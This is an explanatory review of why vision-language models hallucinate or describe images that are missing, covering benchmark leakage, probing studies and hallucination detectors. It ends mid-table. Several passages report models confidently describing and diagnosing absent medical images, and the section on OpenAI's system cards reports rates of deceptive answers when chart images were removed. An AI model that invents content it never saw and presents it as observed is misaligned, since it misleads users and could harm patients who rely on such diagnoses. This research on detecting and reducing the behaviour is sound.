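*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to the way that models train. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average training loss is:

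loss ignoring the image − loss using the image = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If most answers can be predicted from the questions alone, this quantity is small, and a model loses little by ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them. The equation describes ideal models, so it shows that the incentive to use the image can be weak, but not that any particular model ignores it.

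The same argument predicts that a mirage will tend to contain something noteworthy. People mostly share and ask about images that do, so a model will tend to describe such an image if it assumes the kind that usually accompanies the question. Asadi and colleagues' medical results fit this prediction. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but the model diagnosed diseases much more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

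The prompt may have contributed to this result. It stated that there was one attachment, referred to "my skin mole" or "my brain MRI", and asked for a final diagnosis. People who ask such questions are often worried about something. To isolate the prompt's effect, the researchers could ask about an image from a routine check-up and see whether a smaller share of the diagnoses are diseases.

### How much of a benchmark survives without its images

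Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six existing benchmarks without the images or videos. They compared the results with the models' normal accuracy:

mirage score = 100% × accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Each model's average mirage score was between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

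Most of the prompts required the model to select one of the options, so a model that followed instructions could not decline to answer. The mirage score is therefore better evidence about the questions than about whether a model will report that an image is missing.

The mirage score also needs a chance baseline. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has 430 yes/no questions about radiology images. If a model answered 75% of them correctly with the images, random guessing at 50% would still give a mirage score of 67% (50 divided by 75). The last column of this table corrects for this by subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing. That column and the mirage scores for each pair are new calculations from the counts and accuracies in *Mirage*. Chance is 20% on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) and 25% on MMMU-Pro (university subjects).

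| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

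The correction weakens the finding but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.1 still gets about half of its above-chance accuracy on these benchmarks without seeing anything.

On two benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gained more percentage points from images than it scored without them. It scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and it scored 37.9% without images on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points. These figures come from counts that Asadi and colleagues published, and they contradict the researchers' statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model on every benchmark. The counts may come from a separate run, since the researchers published them for a different purpose.

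#### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model could answer benchmark questions from the text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small, 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images. The training data was 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a set of four-option questions about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, the model beat all the frontier VLMs in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled the reference ones.

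Like the text-only classifier that scored 89% on FOIL-COCO, this model was trained on thousands of examples from the same source as the test. It could learn patterns in ReXVQA's questions and wrong options, whereas the radiologists had to read the X-rays. Its success is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require vision, but much weaker evidence about how the frontier models reached their scores, because they didn't receive this training.

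Gemini 3 Pro was also more accurate without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have learned the structure of these datasets, and perhaps some of the test questions, from the internet.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Researchers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and telling a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without mentioning it. In the guessing version, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and write down its reason. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in this version on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did better when the missing image wasn't mentioned in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

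A blind baseline that prompts a model to guess can underestimate how many questions the model can answer from text alone.

Asadi and colleagues also infer that models have two modes of operation. In their account, a model that behaves as if it has an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. But the guessing prompt changed more than the model's information about the image. The phrase "best guess" may reduce the model's effort, and asking for a reason changes the task. Giving GPT-5.1 the images and still asking for its best guess would test this. If accuracy still fell, the wording would explain at least part of the difference. The comparison also covers only one model.

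### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to repair existing benchmarks. Each model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. B-Clean then deletes every question that at least one model answered correctly, and the models answer the remaining questions with images.

With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark. Some of those questions would have been removed just because a model guessed correctly. A random guesser gets a five-option question wrong 80% of the time, so three independent guessers all get it wrong 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time, and B-Clean would remove the other 48.8%. Only the "Removed" column below comes from Asadi and colleagues. The other two are new calculations, and the last assumes that the models answered each question correctly or incorrectly independently of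 one another.

| Benchmark | Removed | Three random guessers | The three models' real blind accuracies, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (5 options) | 77.0% | 48.8% | 79.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | 74.3% | 48.8% | 82.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | 75.3% | 57.8% | 85.5% |

The models removed far more questions than random guessers would have, so the text helped them. But on MicroVQA, their correct answers overlapped barely more than if they had been unrelated. This fits better with wording that rules out an option or two in many questions and leaves the models to guess among the rest. If the wording gave away some answers and didn't help with others, all three models should have answered mostly the same questions correctly. The overlap may also be low because the models used different clues.

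#### Scores below chance

After the filter, scores on MicroVQA fell sharply with the images restored. GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63.5% to 22.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%. Guessing would score 20%, so the models seem barely able to use microscope images.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because 20% is the wrong baseline for the filtered set. All three models got every remaining question wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. Suppose 100 questions remain, and a model reads the image correctly on 10, repeats its earlier wrong answer on 50, and makes a new random guess on 40, of which 8 are right. It scores 18%, below chance, even though the images helped it. With only 240 questions left, bad luck could also account for some of GPT-5.1's shortfall.

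B-Clean also discards most of the questions on which images made a difference. A question that one model answers correctly by luck can still be a good test of vision for a model that guesses wrong. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images and about 717 with them, a net gain of 382. By a new calculation from the published figures, only about 56 of that gain came from the 240 questions that B-Clean kept. The other 85% came from questions that it deleted. The deleted share was about 80% for GPT-5.1 and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

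Asadi and colleagues say that filtered scores are only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and note that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. They finished about 2 points apart on one, which had 514 questions, and 1 point apart on the other, which had 428, so the differences could easily be noise.

Asking each question several times without its image, and removing it only if a model answered correctly several times, would mean fewer questions were removed because of lucky guesses. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra rarely repeated its correct answers across three tries without images, so this rule would have kept most of the questions it had answered correctly.

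### OpenAI's missing-image tests

OpenAI's results look much better than those on Phantom-0, at least for one model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report OpenAI released with the model, describes a test that removes all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, to 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete, some with a missing image or other input, and rewarded it for admitting this.

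The 9% figure is hard to reconcile with Phantom-0's average of over 60%, since the models tested there included GPT-5. Part of the difference may come from definitions. OpenAI calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. If a model reasons as if there were an image and then describes it, its answer might not meet that definition but would count as a mirage. Asadi and colleagues' judge also saw only the final reply and counted any answer without a caveat as a mirage.

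CharXiv's questions are also all about charts, and they may be closer to the missing-input tasks that GPT-5 trained on than requests to name a bird or transcribe a note are. Asadi and colleagues tested some models with little or no reasoning, whereas OpenAI's 9% is for a model that reasons before it answers. To find out which differences matter, someone would have to ask the same version of GPT-5 both sets of questions and have both judges score all the replies.

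Later figures suggest that results depend heavily on the definition and the prompt. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, measures whether the model tries to answer the chart questions.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's high rate to strict instructions, which the model followed instead of reporting that it had no image. Asking Qwen2.5-VL for a direct answer had a similar effect. But strict instructions made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 was still 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient ones. The improvement in GPT-5 therefore did not last through the next two versions, unless the change in what OpenAI counted explains the whole rise from 9%.

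It is less clear how newer models behave. The deception checks in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) use prompts typical of ordinary traffic, in which missing images may be rare. On health questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses past conversations to forecast how often its flagship model will produce disallowed content, but excludes conversations with images.

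Anthropic tests Claude Mythos Preview for a related failure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results, one set of 500 prompts refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. The missing item can be any kind of file, so the results would not be directly comparable with Phantom-0's.

### One failure or two

A model might answer a question about a missing X-ray because the question's wording suggests an answer, or because the model forms something like an internal picture of a typical X-ray and describes it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call the first failure textual biases and the second spurious images, and argue that the two are separate. They suspect that both also occur when a real image is present.

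To look for this, they compared each model's answers with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used very similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model had said it couldn't answer without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity. To limit clues from the wording, they paired rephrasings of the same question that had received different labels.

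The labels were easier to predict on VQA-RAD than on MMMU-Pro or MedXpertQA. For Qwen3-VL-32B, a classifier using one layer's activity was right 72% of the time on VQA-RAD and about 57% on the other two. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that VQA-RAD produces mostly spurious images, while the other benchmarks produce a mixture of both failures that is harder for one classifier to recognise.

Their supporting evidence is a measure called the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI), which shows how much the question's text helps the model:

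PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

With natural logarithms, a question that raised the correct answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 would have a PHI of about 1.1. For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. So VQA-RAD's text made the correct answer less likely on average, but the model still produced mirage-like answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this to mean that the model was drawing on an imagined image.

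The evidence for two separate failures is suggestive at best. VQA-RAD's questions are short and many have yes/no answers, so they differ from the other benchmarks' questions in more than how easily the answer can be guessed from the text. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that correctly reads a normal X-ray still gets the mirage-like label if it would have guessed "normal" without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions by whether a person would need the image. If both failures were present in those benchmarks, training on each group separately should have made the labels easier to predict, but it did not.

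Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis and say that testing it requires changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect on its answers. If they are right, rewriting questions to remove textual clues would prevent only some mirages, because a model could still form an internal representation of a typical X-ray from a question without such clues.

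## What the model's internal signals show

If a model reports a snowboard in the skiing photograph, it may not have encoded the skis clearly enough to tell them from a snowboard. Or it may have encoded them clearly and still written "snowboard" because of the question or the words before it. A better vision encoder would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by examining hidden states, the vectors that a model computes between its input and its output.

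### Linear probes

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads one fact from hidden states. To test whether a model encodes dogs, a researcher runs it on many images with and without dogs and records the hidden state h at one layer. The probe then learns a weight for each number in h (the weights together form w), plus a constant b:

P(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe is accurate on new images, the layer it was trained on contains information about dogs that a weighted sum can extract. A large classifier would be less informative, because it might do much of the recognition itself.

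If the probe is right much more often than the model's answers are, the model seems to encode the object and then output something else. Vo and colleagues found such a gap with five-legged animals.

### POPEv2: objects under a black patch

Li and colleagues looked for the same gap with missing objects. They used POPEv2, the test in which LLaVA-1.5-7B reported about half of the objects hidden by black patches as present. Its 500 photographs come from COCO's training set, so the models were trained on the originals. Each hidden object took up 5% to 25% of the image, and people checked that it was no longer visible.

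| Model | Visible objects confirmed | Masked objects denied |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% |

Most of the models were much better at confirming visible objects than at denying masked ones. Li and colleagues conclude that good vision matters more than the size of the language model, since LLaVA-NeXT, which processes images at higher resolution, did better than LLaVA-1.5 at either size. That conclusion doesn't explain why larger versions of Qwen2-VL were steadily worse at denying masked objects. Perhaps larger models are better at guessing what the mask hides. If a lead runs from someone's hand into a black rectangle, there is probably a dog behind it, so "yes" is a sensible answer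 when asked whether the image contains a dog, but the test counts it as wrong. BEAF avoids this ambiguity by replacing the removed object with background.

Li and colleagues also argue that models hallucinate more on images from their training data. LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 on masked photographs from COCO's validation set, which it had not trained on, than on masked training photographs. This evidence is weak because it comes from one model family and the two sets of photographs may differ in difficulty. In a more informative check, LLaVA-1.5 wrote new captions for its training images and hallucinated many objects, although the captions it had learned from contained almost none. It therefore can't simply have been repeating mistakes in those captions.

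#### What the probe can show

The probing experiment covered one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one type of object, dogs. Li and colleagues trained and selected the probes on 7,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with dogs, and tested them on 177 photographs in which a patch covered the dog. Probes on the image tokens were 100% accurate at the start and still 94.92% accurate in the last layer, while the model's own answers were right 80.79% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain the right information and that the language modelling head, which turns the final hidden state into word probabilities, fails to use it.

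The probe was right on 168 photographs and the model on 143. Dogs also seem to be an easy case, since the same model denied the presence of only 49.0% of masked objects across all of POPEv2. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the objects that caused most of the errors.

The black patch may have helped the probe as well. The probe's training images had no patches, so it can't have learned that a patch means "no dog". But the correct output was "no" for all 177 test images, so a probe that output "no" for any unfamiliar image would have scored 100%. A fairer test would include photographs in which the patch covers something else and leaves the dog visible.

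The two scores also reflect different tendencies to answer "yes". The probe was trained on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, while LLaVA-1.5 leans strongly towards "yes". That bias would lower the model's score on a test where the answer is always "no", even if the probe and the model had identical information.

Blaming the language modelling head is even harder to justify. The head receives only the last layer's hidden state for the final token, whereas the probes used an average over all the image tokens or all the text tokens. Information that remains in the image tokens at the last layer can't reach the head, so the failure may have happened earlier, when attention didn't carry that information to the final token.

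#### Obliviate

Li and colleagues designed a fix called Obliviate that retrains only the language modelling head, about 2% of the model's parameters. The model first writes new captions for its training images. Software then compares them with the original captions and picks out phrases that contain a hallucinated object, such as "the room also contains a TV". Training lowers the probability of these phrases while preserving the correct answers:

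loss = −log P(correct answers) + α × log P(hallucinated phrases)

The setting α controls how strongly the model unlearns the phrases. At the highest value tested, the captions sometimes became repetitive.

The table shows the effect on four models. The figures for visible objects are new calculations from the published scores.

| Model | Masked objects denied | Visible objects confirmed | Captions with a wrong object |
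|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2% → 80.0% | 92.8% → 85.8% | 17.7% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% → 91.6% | 88.4% → 92.2% | 18.0% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 35 points on masked objects and lost 13 on visible ones, so much of the change is a shift from "yes" to "no". Qwen2-VL-2B, which had leaned slightly towards "no", shifted the other way. Obliviate seems to reduce a model's bias towards either answer as well as make it more accurate. The effect on captions was large for LLaVA-1.5 but small for the newer models. The caption scores don't include recall, so some of the effect may come from naming fewer objects.

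On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, retraining only the head gave a POPEv2 F1 of 83.4%, compared with 80.4% for retraining the whole model. This shows that the head is a good place to apply a correction, but it doesn't show that the errors start there, because making "yes" less likely in the head would also offset a bias from any earlier layer.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A probe can also read information that has no effect on the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, tested for this with a matching task. One image has a marked shape, and the model has to find the same shape among four lettered options in a second image. Zhang's probe read only the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. Zhang also calibrated the model's answers on separate data to correct any general preference for one letter. POPEv2's comparison had neither safeguard.

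With abstract squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time and the probe 64%. After calibration, the gap was still 21 points, so the model held information that its answers didn't reflect. Zhang then removed the part of the hidden state that the probe was reading, and in another test made it two or four times stronger. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, which showed that the model's answers didn't depend on the signal the probe had found.

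The result was different for real photographs. When the task was to match the same part of two different objects, the probe did no better than the model's calibrated answers. A readout from the image tokens beat the probe by 16 points, so the image tokens contained more of the needed information. This extra information never reached the position where the model forms its answer. The same thing could have happened with LLaVA's masked dogs.

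Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested models on Vo and colleagues' altered animals and trained small neural networks to read the count from the prompt's final token at every layer. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the usual count, the readout assigned the true count a probability above 50% in at least one middle layer in 49.8% of cases. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. In later layers, the readout generally favored the usual count. Counting a success at any one of several layers is generous, but these results suggest that the models had encoded the extra leg in many of the cases they got wrong.

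They then tested which layers affect the answer. They ran the 3-billion-parameter model on a normal image, such as an ostrich with two legs, and replaced the final token's hidden state at one layer with the state from the edited image, where the ostrich has three. The measure was how far this moved the model from "2" towards "3":

margin = logit(true count in the edited image) − logit(usual count)

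Replacing the model's internal state in the middle layers had almost no effect on its answer. At layer 27 of 36, the attention step raised the effect from 0.067 to 0.227, and it reached 0.301 by the last layer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the count can be read from the internal state long before it influences the answer.

The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignores the earlier information. The image tokens still came from the two-legged ostrich, so later layers could read the normal image again and undo an early change. The result fits a model that collects most of its visual evidence late. The size of the final effect is more revealing, because replacing the last state gives the model's full response to the edited image. That shift of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the true count over the usual one by only about 1.35, so the extra leg hardly changed the model's preference.

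Other tasks show similar gaps. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on rendered scenes with a misleading vertical layout, a Qwen model's object vectors gave the correct depth order 99.0% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 42.8% of the time. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) warns that a successful probe doesn't prove a model has solved a problem internally, since the probe may use information that the model can't use when it writes.

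If changing the model recovers the right answer, that is better evidence that the information is usable. Rudman and colleagues recovered right answers by switching off a few attention heads, which stopped their models from copying false numbers from the prompt.

### Detectors that read internal signals

Hidden states, attention weights and word probabilities can also be used to flag wrong objects while a model is writing. Unlike CHAIR, the detectors described here need no reference captions. Each gives every object word a score, and a higher score means the word is more likely to be a hallucination.

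The simplest detectors use only the model's word probabilities. One scores each word by −log P(word), so less probable words look more suspect. If the model gave "skis" a probability of 0.5 and "snowboard" 0.3, their scores would be 0.69 and 1.20. Another uses entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. But a language prior can make a wrong word probable because it suits the preceding text.

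The logit lens looks for the word in the image tokens instead. It applies the language modelling head to a hidden state that the model would normally process further, which gives a rough idea of the words that state represents. A detector called Internal Confidence (IC) does this for every image token at every layer:

IC = 1 − highest probability of the word in any image token at any layer

If one image token gives "skis" a probability of 0.8 and none gives "snowboard" more than 0.1, the scores are 0.2 and 0.9.

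Contextual Lens (CL) scores a word as 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and that of any image token. GLSim combines the word's similarity to the image tokens that match it best with its similarity to the last token of the prompt, which can contain information from the whole image.

Two other detectors use attention. SVAR adds up the word's attention to the image tokens, over layers 5 to 18 in LLaVA-1.5, and flags the word if the total is low. PAS adds up the word's attention to the caption so far, usually in the first layer, and flags the word if the total is high. A more detailed method in *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) measures how scattered a word's attention is across the image and how well the word matches any region that contains an object.

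#### The case for PAS

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, start from the idea that a hallucinated word depends little on the image. They express this as the mutual information between the image and the next word:

I(image; word | text so far) = H(word | text so far) − H(word | text so far, image)

H is entropy, so the difference measures how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty about the next word. The model can't directly predict a word without an image, so the researchers averaged its predictions over a set of other images, one for each object category, which took 80 extra runs with COCO. The resulting detector had an average AUROC of 74.5%, and the best variant reached 82.2%.

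PAS needs no extra runs and averaged 85.0% on three older models and two datasets, compared with 80.3% for SVAR. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues conclude that heavy attention to earlier words is a sign that the model has stopped relying on the image and is unreliable. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where some of the researchers work, says in an announcement that PAS could eventually support reliability checks in fields such as medical imaging (Clark, 2026, *Seeing Or Guessing?*).

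Some of their own results point to a simpler explanation. In the first layer, the average AUROC was 84.8% for attention to earlier caption words, 84.7% for attention to the instruction, and 83.5% for attention to the marker at the start of the input, which is the same for every image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues note that attention weights must add up to 1, so these totals tend to move together.

Position in the caption would also make PAS and hallucinations rise together. Suppose a model spread its attention evenly over 600 image and prompt tokens and all the caption tokens so far. A word that follows 20 caption tokens would give them 3% of its attention, and a word that follows 100 would give them 14%. PAS would rise along the caption even if the model relied on the image equally throughout. Since hallucinations are more common late in captions, PAS could detect them just by tracking position.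 The main comparisons in *PAS* don't include position as a baseline.

### How much of the signal is position

Chen and colleagues, at Princeton University, added that baseline, which scored each object only by its position in the caption and used neither the image nor the word itself. They tested seven detectors on captions that six models wrote for 5,000 COCO images. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Average of six models | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Gemma 4 E4B |
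|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 70.3% | 72.2% | 65.4% |
| Entropy | 71.9% | 73.6% | 67.3% |
| CL | 73.2% | 82.3% | 53.9% |
| IC (logit lens) | 76.2% | 74.8% | 69.8% |
| GLSim | 79.5% | 82.8% | 80.2% |
| PAS | 81.2% | 83.4% | 74.9% |
| SVAR | 81.3% | 81.4% | 76.2% |
| Position alone | 79.7% | 83.2% | 72.2% |

On average, position came within 1.6 points of the best detector. Dividing position by the caption's length raised its average to 80.5%, and on LLaVA-1.5-13B this version beat all seven detectors, although it works only once the caption is complete. Position did less well on newer models, trailing GLSim by 8 points on Gemma 4 E4B and SVAR by 5 points on Qwen3-VL-8B. It was also weaker on another set of photographs, Objects365, where it averaged 66.0% and GLSim averaged 71.4%.

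#### Removing the earlier sentences

A detector could be as accurate as a prediction based only on an object's position in the caption, yet not rely on position. To test whether detectors rely on it, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence or later in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions and deleted all the sentences before them. This moved each object earlier but also removed the information in those sentences. In a second version, they replaced the sentences with generic ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." That removed most of the information but left the object in roughly the same place.

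They used the difference between the two results to estimate the effect of position. For example, if deleting the sentences lowered a score by 1.00 and replacing them lowered it by 0.07, position would account for 93% of the drop. Position accounted for about 20% of the drop for CL, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. The attention detectors therefore responded almost entirely to the amount of text before the word rather than its content.

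Word probability, by contrast, gave higher hallucination scores when the earlier sentences were removed, probably because an object is harder to predict without the preceding text. In Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, the internal detectors depended less directly on position, although SVAR and PAS still followed the same general pattern.

#### Removing the image

Chen and colleagues also kept each caption but replaced its photograph with a blank grey image. A detector that relies on the image should then rate every object as likely hallucinated and no longer separate real objects from hallucinated ones. Word probability, entropy and IC fell to chance or below, and CL and GLSim fell nearly to chance. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS hardly changed, so they could separate the original caption's errors from its correct words almost as well without the photograph. But without the image, SVAR got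 worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and PAS got worse on InternVL2.

The internal detectors' advantage over word probability also came mainly from detecting hallucinations that persisted with a blank image, which Chen and colleagues class as language-based. On hallucinations that changed with the image, word probability and entropy did about as well as the internal detectors, and they beat all five on Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.

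Relying on position becomes a problem when a user asks for a different order. When LLaVA-1.5-13B described the smallest things first, its errors came earlier, and the accuracy of the detectors SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance. The drop was smaller on the newer models. Someone with poor eyesight might well ask for small details first, and these detectors would then be least reliable where errors are most likely.

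#### Combining the detectors

Internal signals contain information beyond position. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to combine the detectors' scores, adding them in groups, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure is high when a detector finds most errors with few false alarms.

| Signals used for LLaVA-1.5-13B | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
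| Position, SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| Plus CL and GLSim | 0.61 |
| Plus IC | 0.66 |
| Plus word probability and entropy | 0.71 |

Position alone scored about 0.51, so SVAR and PAS added almost nothing for this model, though they helped more with Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. Word probability and entropy, the weakest detectors on their own, raised the score by another 0.05. The full combination had an AUROC of 89%, about 6 points above position alone. Unlike the separate detectors, it needed labelled images for training.

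### HaloProbe: taking position into account

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in the evidence on attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, correct objects receive more attention to the image on average than hallucinated ones, and SVAR is based on this difference. But at most individual positions in the captions, hallucinated objects receive at least as much attention as correct ones.

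This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. Invented attention scores show how it works:

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Share of mentions that are early | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | 10 | 5 | 80% | 9 |
| Hallucinated objects | 11 | 6 | 20% | 7 |

Attention to the image is higher for hallucinated objects than for correct ones both early and late in a caption. Their average is still lower, because most of them come late, when attention to the image is low for every word. Repetition also distorts the comparison, because attention to the image is higher for first mentions than for repeats, and captions repeat real objects more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between correct and hallucinated objects almost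 disappeared.

Their detector, HaloProbe, handles position and repetition separately from the model's internal signals. One small network estimates g, the chance that an object is real given only its position and how often the caption has mentioned it. A larger network estimates f from the internal signals. It trains on data that Zohrabi and colleagues rebalanced so that half the objects at any position are real, which stops it from using position as a shortcut. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

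P(real) = f·g / (f·g + (1 − f)·(1 − g))

If the internal signals count slightly against an object (f = 0.4), the result is 0.86 early in a caption, where perhaps 90% of objects are real, and 0.40 late in the caption, where perhaps half are real.

HaloProbe also measures each attention head separately instead of averaging over the whole model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it records how strong and how scattered the attention to the image is in each of the 1,024 heads, both at the object word and at the next step. With a few other measurements, this gives 4,102 numbers per object word. The table shows what each type of information contributed.

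| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position and repetition only | 81.7% |
| Everything except attention | 82.8% |
| Internal signals only | 92.1% |
| Everything | 93.5% |

Attention is therefore informative if a trained classifier can use each head separately. Some of the 92.1% may still reflect position, since attention patterns change along the caption. On test data that Zohrabi and colleagues balanced by position, the network for internal signals scored 87.7%, so most of its ability doesn't depend on position. With ordinary training instead of the special training, the same network scored nearly as high (87.6%), although its accuracy was lower (72.5% compared with 77.6%).

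HaloProbe's overall accuracy of 90.0% is only about 5 points above the roughly 84.6% that would come from calling every object real. Its AUROC can't be compared directly with the Princeton results, because HaloProbe was trained on about 2,500 labelled images and its test included repeated mentions, which are usually correct. An earlier trained classifier that also used separate attention heads reached 90.2% on a different sample of COCO images.

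HaloProbe still has difficulty when objects appear in unusual positions in a caption. Zohrabi and colleagues tested it on hallucinated objects from early in the captions and correct ones from late in the captions, the reverse of the usual pattern. It was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for an ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. It relies less on position than competing methods, but it might still make mistakes when a prompt asks for small objects to be described first.

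Even so, the scores are good enough to improve ordinary captions. Zohrabi and colleagues marked the objects that HaloProbe classified as hallucinated and had GPT-5 delete them with as few other changes as possible. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL. F1 barely changed for either model, which means the edits also removed some real objects.

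## Attempts to make models follow the image

If a language prior makes a model wrongly write "snowboard", weakening the prior should make that error less common, so each attempted fix also tests what causes the errors. But error rates can fall for other reasons. A model may say "yes" more often on a test where it used to say "no" too often, pick its words less randomly, or write captions that name fewer objects. A fix is good evidence about the cause only if it reduces errors more than simple controls that make those changes alone.

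### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in 2023 as a fix that needs no training. At each step, the model predicts the next word twice, once from the photograph and once from a copy with random noise added. The noise should hide the objects, so the second prediction should mostly reflect habit. VCD uses it to correct the first. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

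score(word) = (1 + α) × logit(word | photograph) − α × logit(word | noisy copy)

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities. The setting α, usually 1, controls the strength of the correction. Suppose a model is choosing among only three words to name the next object in the skiing photograph. The logits in this example are invented.

| Word | Logit with the photograph | Logit with the noisy copy | VCD score |
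|---|---|---|---|
| skis | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| snowboard | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| teapot | −1.0 | −5.5 | 3.5 |

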